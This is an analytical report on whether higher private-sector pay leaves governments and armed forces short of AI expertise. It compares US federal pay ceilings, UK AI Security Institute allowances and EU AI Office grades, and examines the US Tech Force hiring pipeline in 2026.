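# Private Sector Pay and the Supply of AI Expertise to Governments and Armed Forces

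## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from analyzing surveillance data to processing benefit claims. They need people who can build AI systems, adapt others' systems, test them and judge what suppliers offer, but private employers want the same people. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay their leading researchers many times a senior official's salary. Many officials and researchers conclude that this pay gap leaves public bodies short of AI expertise, and that the shortage makes them depend on contractors, delays military programs and weakens public oversight of AI.

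Few people dispute the pay gap. *Recruiting AI talent*, a guide from the US General Services Administration (GSA), concedes that government cannot compete with industry on salary and bonuses, but says it can compete on interesting and meaningful work. People disagree about how many posts are empty because of pay, and how much of the delay and weak oversight results from those vacancies.

### How the argument developed

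Brundage and Bryson (2016) made an early version of this claim in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, observing that industry salaries greatly exceeded those in government and that most of the top AI students went to universities or companies. As an example of thin public expertise, they cited the US Department of Transportation, which had needed NASA's help to investigate reports of Toyota cars accelerating on their own. They also blamed "byzantine" hiring rules and the low prestige of government jobs. Pay alone doesn't easily explain why many of those students chose universities, which seldom pay as much as technology companies.

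In *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government*, Raff (2018) calculated that the average American data scientist already earned as much as an official at GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule (GS), the pay scale for most federal white-collar staff. An agency that matched market pay would have to hire people at a senior grade, with no promotion left to offer them. Raff called pay "one significant roadblock" and expected it to remain one. But most of his paper covers things a manager could change without Congress, such as computing power, training, conference travel and autonomy. He also recommended using contractors to get around the pay scale. His employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, is a large US government contractor and stood to gain from this advice, though he admitted that contractors also struggle to keep AI staff.

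The best-known statement of the claim came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan US body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, formerly the second-ranking official at the US Department of Defense. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, describes an "alarming talent deficit" at the department and the intelligence agencies and calls it the greatest obstacle to the country being "AI-ready" by 2025. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work call the lack of people the greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI for national security.

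The commissioners listed uncompetitive salaries among the obstacles to recruitment, along with cumbersome hiring and slow security clearance, but wrote that the biggest obstacle was the perception, often accurate, that technical people in government cannot do meaningful work with modern tools. Later accounts can easily omit this ranking. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could call up AI experts in an emergency, cites the deficit the Commission reported and attributes it partly to salaries and slow clearance, but does not mention the obstacle the commissioners put first. The Commission published little evidence for the ranking. Its footnote cites staff discussions with two Pentagon technology bodies in May 2019.

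Other researchers questioned whether the deficit was as large as the commissioners thought. Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, interviewed 31 experts, nearly all from the armed services, and examined personnel records for 12 civilian occupations. They concluded that the Pentagon already employed more people with AI skills than its leaders realized, but failed to identify, value and use them. At a closed meeting of specialists in August 2024, one participant argued that attracting AI talent was not the issue, because plenty of technologists wanted to work for government but many gave up during the long wait to be hired. Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski (2025), in *Government as an Employer of AI Talent*, record that the other participants quickly agreed. Both sources are useful correctives, but neither measures the deficit. The interviewees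 were not a representative sample, job titles are a rough proxy for AI skill, and the specialists at the meeting were giving opinions, even if well-informed ones.

### Four links in a chain

Taken apart, the claim is a chain of four statements:

1. **Pay:** companies offer more than public bodies do for comparable AI work.
2. **Staffing:** because of that gap, experts do not join public bodies or do not stay.
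3. **Dependence:** because it lacks experts of its own, the state buys expertise from outside.
4. **Results:** because it relies on outsiders, its programs slow down and its oversight weakens.

Any one link in the claim can be false even if the others are true, but people who quote the claim usually offer evidence for the pay link and treat it as evidence for the rest.

According to participants in the 2024 meeting, some agencies close much of the pay gap by hiring technical staff at GS-13 to GS-15. These recruits then find that their careers have stalled, because they started near the top of the scale, and the agency may lose them anyway. Conversely, an agency with a large pay gap can still fill its posts if the work is attractive enough, as the Commission and GSA both hoped.

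Agencies may also depend on contractors for reasons other than a lack of staff. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzes the AI uses that US agencies reported for 2025. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed systems whose origin agencies disclosed, while projects still in development were split about evenly between in-house work and contracting. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building up their own capacity, so that newer projects rely on it more, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put anything into service. Only the second explanation fits the claim. The figures exclude the armed forces because the Pentagon is exempt from this reporting, and agencies did not say who developed more than half of the uses they reported.

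The results link covers two outcomes, program speed and oversight, that can move in opposite directions. Hiring a contractor may well speed a program up, and LawAI recommends standing contracts for that reason. But it may also erode the in-house expertise a public body needs to specify, test and refuse what a supplier offers. The commissioners warned that agencies which rely solely on contractors will become unable to make sound purchases independently of them. Oversight can also be thin with no contractor involved. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The vacancies could mean that candidates refused the salary or that the department never made hiring a priority.

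### Who counts as AI talent

Much of the disagreement about shortages comes from people counting different workers. Four kinds matter here.

The headlines about pay are about researchers who train frontier models. LawAI notes that the best of them can earn seven- or even eight-figure packages, while federal employees' pay is capped at six figures. A ministry or army that licenses a finished model may not need to employ any of these researchers.

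Engineers who adapt and deploy AI take an existing model or method, connect it to an agency's data and keep it running. *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, a plan by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, includes a workforce model that the Commission developed in 2019. Within this group of engineers, the model separates "AI developers", who select data and train models, from "deployment specialists", who install and maintain the systems and need education roughly equivalent to a technical certificate. Armed forces already run vocational courses at that level, so they can train deployment specialists themselves without having to outbid other employers.

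Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, security flaws and behavior the developer did not intend. The work is specialized and government teams are small. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, had just over 20 staff in late 2025, when it was still called CAISI.

Another group is the officials who buy and regulate AI, including contracting officers, program managers, lawyers and policy analysts. Few of them write code, but Gehlhaus and colleagues include acquisition staff and program managers in the AI workforce, arguing that no system reaches its users without them. Participants in the 2024 meeting took a similarly broad view.

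A shortage of one kind of expert is poor evidence of a shortage of another. One official told LawAI's researchers that US cyber agencies had many strong cybersecurity specialists but an acute lack of people able to manage projects that combine cybersecurity with AI. Another described the understaffing at the national laboratories as less severe than elsewhere. The definition of expertise can also determine whether a study finds a shortage. Gehlhaus and colleagues count electrical and mechanical engineers who could do AI work after a little training, and find plenty, while LawAI counts specialists who could diagnose a misbehaving model within days, and finds few. These findings can both be right because they describe different groups. One kind of expert also cannot always replace another. A frontier developer can supply the Pentagon with excellent engineers, but the Pentagon needs people from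 outside that company to judge its product impartially.

### If pay rose and nothing else changed

A counterfactual test can isolate the effect of pay. Suppose a public body offered AI staff higher pay but changed nothing else, including its hiring process, clearance rules, computers and managers. Would it fill its vacant posts and keep its staff? Would its results improve, meaning that useful systems arrived sooner and testers caught more faults? One of these improvements does not guarantee the next, since an agency might fill every post and then leave its recruits waiting a year for access to data.

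The test can be applied to an example in *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, a 2026 restatement of the claim by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The paper describes a fictional data science graduate named Maya, who applies to the Pentagon despite having an industry offer worth well over twice the salary. After more than five weeks without a reply, and with student loans to repay, she takes the industry job. ARI uses her to illustrate the pay gap, but she had already accepted the lower salary when she applied, and she left because nobody answered. A higher salary might have persuaded her to wait a little longer, but a reply in the first week might have kept her at the salary on offer.

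Real cases are harder to interpret because governments seldom change pay alone. When Congress grants an agency a special hiring authority, a legal exception to the normal rules, it typically waives the slow competitive hiring procedure and often the pay limits too. The law that founded ARPA-E, the energy research funder that Brundage and Bryson use as a model, let it hire quickly and at competitive salaries. If such an agency fills its posts, the cause may be faster hiring, higher pay or both. The most informative evidence therefore comes from cases where one changed without the other, or where candidates and departing staff gave their reasons.

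Several rival explanations compete with pay, and each implies a different answer to the test.

Among obstacles other than pay, practitioners raise slow hiring most often. According to LawAI, even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take from six months to more than a year, and only U.S. citizens can obtain one, which excludes a large share of the AI specialists working in the United States. Raising pay would not make those specialists eligible, and it would do little to attract candidates who cannot wait.

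Rules on conflicts of interest are harder to separate from pay. Many AI experts hold shares or options in their employer, and if they join government they may have to sell them or stay away from matters that affect the company. Having to sell is a financial loss on top of any pay cut, so a high enough government salary could in principle offset it.

The Commission's preferred explanation is the work itself: outdated tools, tasks below a recruit's skills, blocked careers and bureaucracy that slowly defeats ideas. Advocates across the political spectrum also cite low prestige. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, for example, lists low-prestige jobs alongside burdensome hiring and uncompetitive wages. If these critics are right, higher pay would attract people but not keep them.

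A government may also be short of AI staff because it advertises few jobs for them or dismisses the ones it has, and higher salaries would not create the missing posts. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016, just under 3%, explicitly mentioned AI. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government posted just 160 listings for full-time roles requiring AI expertise. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the Pentagon reduced its civilian workforce by about 10% in 2025 and did not consistently analyze the consequences.

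Scarcity is a separate problem, because when the whole economy is short of a skill, one agency's raise may simply move people from another agency. The commissioners doubted that government could end its shortage by recruiting, and cited more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 against 71,000 new graduates a year. Those figures are a poor guide to the job market of 2026, but raises may still only move the rarest specialists between agencies.

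A lack of data and computing power may limit agencies more than a shortage of AI staff does. The Defense Innovation Board warned that recruiting or training AI staff would be ineffective without usable data, adequate infrastructure and a suitable organization. Raff advised agencies that could not yet afford the computing power to postpone their AI plans until they could. If so, agencies might fill their AI posts and still see little change in results.

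The Pentagon, the largest employer in question, lacks the basic records needed to test the claim. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. The Pentagon later undertook to label those roles in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do so. As of September 2025, it had given the auditors no further update. ARI adds that the department has no comprehensive data on which AI staff leave or why. Without such records, nobody can calculate a vacancy rate for AI posts across the Pentagon, let alone how much of it pay explains, so the evidence has to come from single offices, programs and groups of leavers.

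## How far public pay falls below industry pay

Governments publish their pay scales, so anyone can look up what a public AI job pays. Private employers often don't, and much of what AI companies offer comes as shares, whose value keeps changing after the recruit signs. Estimates of the pay gap therefore depend a good deal on which job and which private pay figure a writer uses for the comparison.

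### The US scale and its ceilings

The General Schedule has 15 grades with ten steps in each, and most staff move up the steps through length of service. Basic pay starts at $90,925 for a GS-13 and reaches $164,301 for a GS-15 on the top step, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*. The government then adds a supplement for the local labor market. The supplement is about 27% in Dallas and 46.34% in the San Francisco area, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*.

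By law, no GS salary may exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for the most senior officials. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, puts Level IV at $197,200 for 2026. In Dallas, the last three steps of grade 15 all pay exactly that amount, according to *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's equivalent of the GS table. In San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, the larger supplement means a GS-15 reaches the ceiling at the third step. Further service there adds nothing to the salary unless the ceiling rises.

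Some specialists can earn more than the GS-15 maximum. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* gives a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for senior-level and scientific posts, and the 2026 schedules from the White House (2025) give the same range for senior executives. The maximum for both groups is $209,600 in agencies without certified appraisal systems. The America First Policy Institute compares AI companies' pay with the GS maximum because virtually all technical roles fall under it. That comparison is fair for most staff, but an agency can pay an outstanding scientist up to about $31,000 more than the GS maximum.

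Agencies can also pay bonuses. The America First Policy Institute lists annual awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval, and bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval. But salary, awards and bonuses together may not exceed Level I of the Executive Schedule, now $253,100. For an engineer who already earns the GS maximum of $197,200, a 50% bonus would be $98,600, but the limit allows only $55,900 of it that year.

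A few special authorities allow higher pay. OPM can approve "critical position pay", which according to the Institute could raise pay for certain AI roles above the overall limit. The Pentagon can appoint a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay them more than the regular range for comparable posts. Both authorities make exceptions for particular posts or people rather than giving AI staff their own pay scale. Hiring experts by the day does not avoid the GS limits either, because the highest rate on NIST's sheet, $629.84 a day, is the top basic GS-15 salary divided by the number of working days in a year. *The Government Is Offering $200K Tech Jobs* (Glover, 2025) reported that the US Tech Force, a federal program for early-career technologists, offers salaries of up to $200,000, which is close to the GS ceiling.

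ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes a separate pay authority for AI and data science jobs in national security, exempt from both the GS and the senior executive caps. ARI notes that Congress has already separated some pay from the GS in the Cyber Excepted Service, the Pentagon's personnel system for cyber staff.

### What similar private workers earn

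These ceilings affect only people whose market salary is near or above them. For federal civilians in general, the most careful comparison is the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024). It compares the cost of employing federal workers with that of private workers who are similar in education, occupation, experience, location, employer size and several personal traits.

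Federal pay relative to similar private-sector workers, 2022:

| Highest qualification | Wages | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Some college | +12% | +91% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | −29% | +1% | −22% |

An employee with a bachelor's degree costs the federal government slightly more than a private employer when pensions, health insurance and paid leave are included. But employees with a doctorate or professional degree earned $62.30 an hour in federal service, compared with $87.40 in the private sector. The difference comes to about $52,000 over a full working year, and federal benefits did not offset any of it.

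These averages probably understate the gap for AI staff. Federal pay varies less than private pay. The median federal worker with a bachelor's degree earned more than their private-sector counterpart, and the federal average was lower only because the best-paid private workers earned so much more. People who can build AI systems are more likely than most to be among those top earners. The Congressional Budget Office also left out stock options, covered every occupation from nursing to law, and used data from 2022, before most of the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

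The office also compared federal agencies with big companies, which pay better than small ones, because the agencies themselves are big. Without that adjustment, the overall wage gap falls from 10% to 4%. The 10% figure is the better one if big companies pay more for specialized skill that federal workers also have.

The benefits in the table may also be worth less to a recruit than they cost the employer. The Congressional Budget Office cites research suggesting that workers would give up pay equal to only a small part of what a better pension costs to fund. A 25-year-old with student debt and no plan to stay until retirement might reasonably ignore the pension and look only at the wage column.

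Between 2011 and 2015, federal workers with a bachelor's degree earned 5% more in wages than similar private-sector workers, but by 2022 they earned 10% less. The main cause was that across-the-board federal raises were smaller than private wage growth. The raise for 2026 was 1%.

RAND, a US research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, reached a similar view of scientists and engineers. A RAND study of the Pentagon's technical workforce cites earlier research in which the average difference between public and private pay "is not that large" after adjusting for the make-up of the two workforces. RAND's *Compensation and Benefits for Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Workers* adds two cautions. The best data sets for the two sectors define and collect income differently. Some groups also did earn more in the private sector, so the researchers recommended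 checking whether recruitment problems are acute for those groups. AI specialists could easily be one of them, and an average over all technical staff would hide their pay gap.

RAND interviewed private-sector recruiting experts about federal pay. ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* reports that the recruiters agreed emphatically that the federal pay scale was not sufficient. One said that their company paid software engineers more than the law allows any GS-15 or senior executive to earn, which on the 2026 scales would mean more than $228,000. The recruiters and the statisticians can both be right, because the recruiters were describing the people their companies compete for, while the statisticians were averaging over everyone. But recruiters know more about what their companies offer than about how candidates respond, so the interviews are better evidence of the size of the gap at the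 top than of how many candidates it deters.

### The $55,000 graduate

ARI's story about Maya, a fictional graduate, is the source of an often-repeated comparison between $55,000 for an entry-level federal data scientist and $145,000 in industry. ARI also drew the figures as a bar chart, with federal entry pay at 38% of the private offer. The chart looks like survey data to anyone who sees it without the story.

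The federal salary in this comparison is realistic. A GS-7 starts at just under $55,000 in Dallas and about $63,000 in the San Francisco area. According to ARI, a young engineer without a master's degree typically cannot enter above that grade. In Dallas, a GS-9 starts at $67,100 and a GS-12 at $97,307, so a recruit who was promoted quickly would soon earn more than $55,000, though a company would presumably promote her too.

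The private-sector figure is harder to defend. ARI describes the $145,000 as an offer from a "mid-tier tech firm", with shares and a signing bonus on top, but cites no survey or advertisement to support it. As a rough check, private workers in the Congressional Budget Office data who had a bachelor's degree and resembled federal staff earned an average of $50.60 an hour in 2022, or about $105,000 for a full year, and that average includes people in mid-career. Wages have risen since then, but $145,000 for a first job is still well above what most graduates can expect. The offer is believable for Maya, who finished at the top of her class and had already built machine learning models for two years, but it is a poor guide to what the Pentagon would have to pay an ordinary data science graduate.

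### London's allowance and Brussels' grades

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models but has no power to regulate, pays well above the normal civil service scale. Technical staff still receive a civil service base salary, but with a "technical talent allowance" on top. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is part of the ordinary paycheck and staff may spend it as they like. *Expression of Interest*, the institute's job advertisement from the summer of 2026, lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000.

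At the top level, the £145,000 consists of £74,605 in base salary and £70,395 in allowance. The employer also pays a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base. That gives:

- salary: £74,605 + £70,395 = £145,000
- employer pension contribution: 28.97% of £74,605 = £21,613
- total package: £166,613

A contribution on the whole salary would have been £42,007, so the split costs the employee about £20,400 a year in pension funding. The employer actually contributes about 15% of total pay. The next level down, at £125,000 to £135,000, has the same base salary, so promotion to the top level brings a raise but no extra pension.

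The advertised totals have barely changed. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of an advertisement stored in October 2025, gives the same £145,000 total, made up of £68,770 in base pay and a £76,230 allowance. Since then the base has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit gets about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions but the same total salary. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised £105,000 to £135,000 for its fifth and sixth levels. Those levels pay the same in 2026, so inflation has reduced the value of the offers.

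UK AISI's salaries are still high by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a salary of £45,505 to £51,241 for a research engineer eligible for security clearance. In 2026 it offered a team leader £70,179 to £85,000 on a two-year contract. UK AISI's lowest technical salary is about 27% above the top of the engineer's range, so public employers in the same city can evidently pay very different salaries for similar skills.

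The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, has much less flexibility on pay. It hires many of its specialists as contract agents, temporary staff whom the Commission sorts into "function groups" by the level of their work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for candidates to join the enforcement team, places technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists all in function group IV. An expert in testing models for dangerous capabilities is therefore in the same group as a colleague who prepares briefings and organizes meetings. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to at most six years in total.

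Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings at the office offering $55,000 to $120,000, with minimal tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in any member state and almost any other sector, but do not compete with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little flexibility to attract people from companies.

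### Comparing the offers

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares pay at the two public bodies with pay at their private competitors. The EU figures come from the official grades for 2024, and the UK figures from civil service bands and published salary ranges. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google come from salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, filtered for European offices, mainly London, Dublin and Munich. The comparison also includes METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. All figures are base pay, without shares or pensions.

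| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 | $49,000–74,000 | $58,000–101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | not given | not given |
| AI companies in Europe | $241,000–422,000 | $199,000–290,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Office does not match even other public institutions on pay. That is correct for the gross pay of technical staff, but the Office pays policy officers more than UK AISI does. The EU pays by grade, regardless of skill, while UK AISI pays extra for scarce technical skills and pays its policy staff ordinary civil service salaries.

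Tax makes a large difference to the technical comparison. British income tax and national insurance take about 39% of a £145,000 salary, so someone on $175,000 in London keeps about $107,000. Someone on $109,000 in Brussels would keep slightly more than that if they paid no tax. EU staff do pay some tax, so London probably remains ahead at the top of the range, but by far less than the gross figures suggest. At the bottom of the range, the gap between $52,000 in Brussels and $126,000 in London is too large for any tax advantage to close.

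Exchange rates also affect the figures. The UK range of $126,000 to $175,000 matches UK AISI's salaries of £105,000 to £145,000 if a pound is worth about $1.20. Transformer's September 2025 article used a rate of $1.35, which puts the same salaries at roughly $142,000 to $196,000. London's apparent lead over Brussels can therefore change by thousands of dollars even if salaries stay the same. On Transformer's figures, the tops of the two ranges are again about level, at $120,000 in Brussels before its light tax and $120,000 in London after British tax.

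Pensions also complicate the comparison, because UK AISI's contribution is worth another 15% of salary at the top level and the EU has its own staff pension scheme. A candidate who could work in either city would need to compare net pay and pension rights in one currency, and might well find the two offers closer than the published ranges are.

None of these adjustments changes the gap with the companies much. A researcher who moves from UK AISI to a company's London office pays British tax in both jobs and keeps about 53 pence of each additional pound. If anything, base salaries understate what the companies offer, because they exclude shares.

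### Salary and shares at AI companies

Some technical roles in the companies' European offices carry base salaries above $724,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. For the United States, the America First Policy Institute cites Levels.fyi as showing that the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000. The Institute does not say how much of this is salary and how much is shares. The split matters when comparing it with a government offer, because a public body with the legal authority and the money could in principle raise a salary but has no shares to give.

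Private pay that includes shares also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. The Institute reports that over 80% of staff at the chip designer Nvidia have become millionaires, but much of that wealth came from a rise in the share price that nobody could have promised them when they joined. Someone choosing between a federal salary and an offer from an AI company today is comparing a known sum with a partly unknown one, and people weigh that risk differently. After several years of rising valuations, though, few candidates are likely to treat the shares as worthless.

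The largest pay packages in the AI industry are far outside any salary scale. Transformer writes that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta has reportedly offered as much as $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence team. Very few people get offers this large, and these are the offers newspapers are most likely to report.

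### The gap by type of job

The gap is smallest for general technical staff and for officials who buy and manage AI systems without being AI specialists. Their pay is probably near the averages for federal workers with a bachelor's or master's degree, whose total compensation is within about 5% of the private level. This group includes many contracting officers and program managers, and some of the people who install and maintain AI systems. Agencies may still struggle to hire them, but a large pay gap is unlikely to be the main reason.

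For engineers who could work at an AI company, the median pay of more than $500,000, including any shares, is over two and a half times the GS maximum. An agency could narrow the gap with bonuses and special pay authorities, but even at the overall federal limit of $253,100, the private figure would be about twice as high.

Evaluators face a wider spread of offers. For technical work, METR pays roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as UK AISI, and the companies' European offices pay 1.9 to 2.4 times as much as UK AISI before shares. The companies pay about four times as much as the EU AI Office, before tax. The gap is smaller in London than in Brussels partly because Britain made a political choice to add its allowance to a civil service scale that would otherwise have been just as uncompetitive. An evaluator who wants to work on safety and has no interest in a frontier developer's shares can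 still earn far more at METR than in government.

In London, the relative pay gap is wider for policy specialists and lawyers with AI expertise than for engineers, who get more attention in this debate. The companies pay about four times as much as UK AISI for policy work and about three times as much for legal work. An allowance for technical talent does not cover these staff, although a regulator or testing body needs people who can turn a finding into a rule or a contract.

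No public pay scale could match what industry offers the best-known frontier researchers. Even if Congress abolished every ceiling on federal pay, an agency would still need the money to pay them. Meta's largest reported offer to one person was about 11 times the £100 million (about $135 million) with which UK AISI began.

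## Whether better pay fills jobs, tested on the US Tech Force

In December 2025 the US government began offering junior technologists salaries that it normally reserves for senior staff. The program, the US Tech Force, is about as close as a real government comes to raising pay while changing little else. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) planned to recruit about 1,000 people with skills in software, data and AI for two-year posts across federal agencies, and wanted all of them by the end of March 2026. Most would enter at GS-13 or GS-14, earning roughly $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*.

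### A large raise for junior staff

Tech Force paid much more than the US Digital Corps, an older federal program for similar recruits. Digital Corps fellows in Washington start at GS-9 on $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). By May 2026, Tech Force was hiring at GS-14 on $150,000 to $200,000, about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much. Tech Force's first fellow to start work had left college only the year before. Maya, ARI's fictional graduate, would have earned a higher salary there than the $145,000 in her industry offer.

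OPM changed other things along with pay. It tested applicants centrally and passed the successful ones to agencies, which could appoint them faster under Schedule A, a special hiring authority. About 30 technology companies agreed to help with training and to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs. All of this should have made posts easier to fill, yet the program fell far short of 1,000 in March. Reaching that number would not have shown how much pay had helped. The shortfall is more informative because OPM had left agencies' personnel offices, budgets and security checks largely unchanged.

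### From 35,000 names to 500 recruits

More than 35,000 people had expressed interest by mid-January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Expressing interest takes less effort than completing an application, so the number of serious candidates was probably much lower. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, still expected to have more jobs than people to fill them. "Our big challenge is supply," he said, adding that officials at the Internal Revenue Service would take 1,000 recruits the next day if he could find them.

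Applications closed on February 2. OPM sent agencies its first two lists of approved candidates in March, as Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported. Hiring was supposed to finish that month. The lists held 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, and a third list in April added 163 people, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

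Agencies could not hire Tech Force candidates until OPM had approved them, so the March target was out of reach. Even if agencies had immediately hired everyone on the first two lists, they would have had only 554 recruits. Approved candidates were scarce at that point, but it is hard to tell whether OPM's screening was too slow or most of the interested people were unsuitable.

By late May the shortage had shifted to people starting work. Kevin Hennecken, the program's director, said that agencies had hired about 200 people but only about 10 had started. He expected more than 100 to be at work within a month (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). In June the number was about 60 (FedScoop, *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*). On November 17 Kupor put it at about 500, half the original goal (FedScoop,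 *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

| 2026 | Approved candidates on Tech Force lists | Hired | At work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 554 | not given | not given |
| Mid-April | 717 | some offers made | not given |
| Late May | not given | about 200 | about 10 |
| June | 911 | not given | about 60 |
| November 17 | not given | not given | about 500 |

The June list figure comes from a June 2 memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, in which Kupor (2026) told agency heads that OPM had 1,829 qualified technology candidates they could hire immediately. Only 911 were in Tech Force: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. Another 549 came from CyberCorps, which gives cybersecurity students scholarships in return for government service, and 369 were IT specialists for posts at GS-9 or GS-11.

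Hennecken's count of 10 people at work and Kupor's count of 911 people available came less than a week apart, so candidates for this group of jobs were no longer scarce. They had applied knowing the salary and passed the tests, and most were waiting for an agency to choose them. The memo doesn't prove that all 911 would have accepted an offer. Some had probably found other jobs by June, and Kupor urged agencies to move quickly to keep candidates interested.

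The later hiring figures are better evidence. Between June and mid-November the number at work rose by about 440, or close to 90 a month. Pay doesn't appear to have caused the rise, since OPM was still advertising a maximum of just under $200,000 in June. More likely, agencies were working through a queue. They were late even by a looser timetable than the March one. In *US Tech Force*, LawAI understood OPM to be planning a pilot group in the spring and a full cohort of 1,000 by September. OPM says it will still reach its goal.

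### Where candidates waited

The June advertisement for Tech Force's Pentagon track, on the federal jobs site USAJOBS, lists the steps between applying and starting:

1. The applicant sends a résumé and a questionnaire.
2. The applicant takes a general online test of up to two hours and a 90-minute coding test.
3. Reviewers check the résumé and interview those who remain.
4. OPM puts successful candidates on a list that many agencies share, with veterans ahead of everyone else.
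5. An agency interviews candidates, checks references and makes a tentative offer.
6. Investigators carry out a background check and, for some posts, a security clearance investigation.
7. The agency sets a start date and completes the paperwork.

OPM issued its first lists between one and two months after the application deadline. Many people then waited longer than that for an agency to make a choice. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel officials were unused to hiring from a list someone else had compiled. Some also thought they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees, a rule that doesn't apply to Schedule A posts of this kind. At the housing department, selected candidates were only reaching the background check in late May, after an overhaul of its hiring process. The department's chief information officer, Eric Sidle, said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could.

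In his June memo, Kupor named the obstacles that delay selection: finding interview panelists, classifying jobs, confirming funds, starting security checks and having the capacity to bring people in. He did not list salary, but that is limited evidence that pay is sufficient, because OPM had set the pay itself and was writing to agencies about their own delays. The memo also tells agencies to record how many candidates turn offers down. Those counts would be the most direct evidence of whether $150,000 or more is enough.

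Budget constraints limited hiring at the Energy Department. Bridget Carper Arnone, a deputy chief information officer there, had wanted 10 developers but was looking for only one software engineer and one data scientist. More than 100 people applied for the engineering job and about 175 for the other, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. She was also waiting for a certified specialist to approve the job description.

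Agencies have to pay Tech Force salaries out of their own budgets because the program came without money for them, so a high salary can mean fewer recruits. The money that would employ ten Digital Corps fellows at $86,000 covers fewer than six people at $150,000. Any agency with a fixed budget faces this tradeoff, though Arnone did not blame the salary level for her shorter list.

The loudest complaint was about veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces priority for many federal jobs. Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, a federal program that sets security standards for cloud products. FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments* quotes his July LinkedIn post, in which he said that Tech Force had not let his team look at other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans. He also said that personnel staff had reviewed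 only veterans for FedRAMP. Waterman's employer, GSA, rejected the criticism and put him on leave for about a month.

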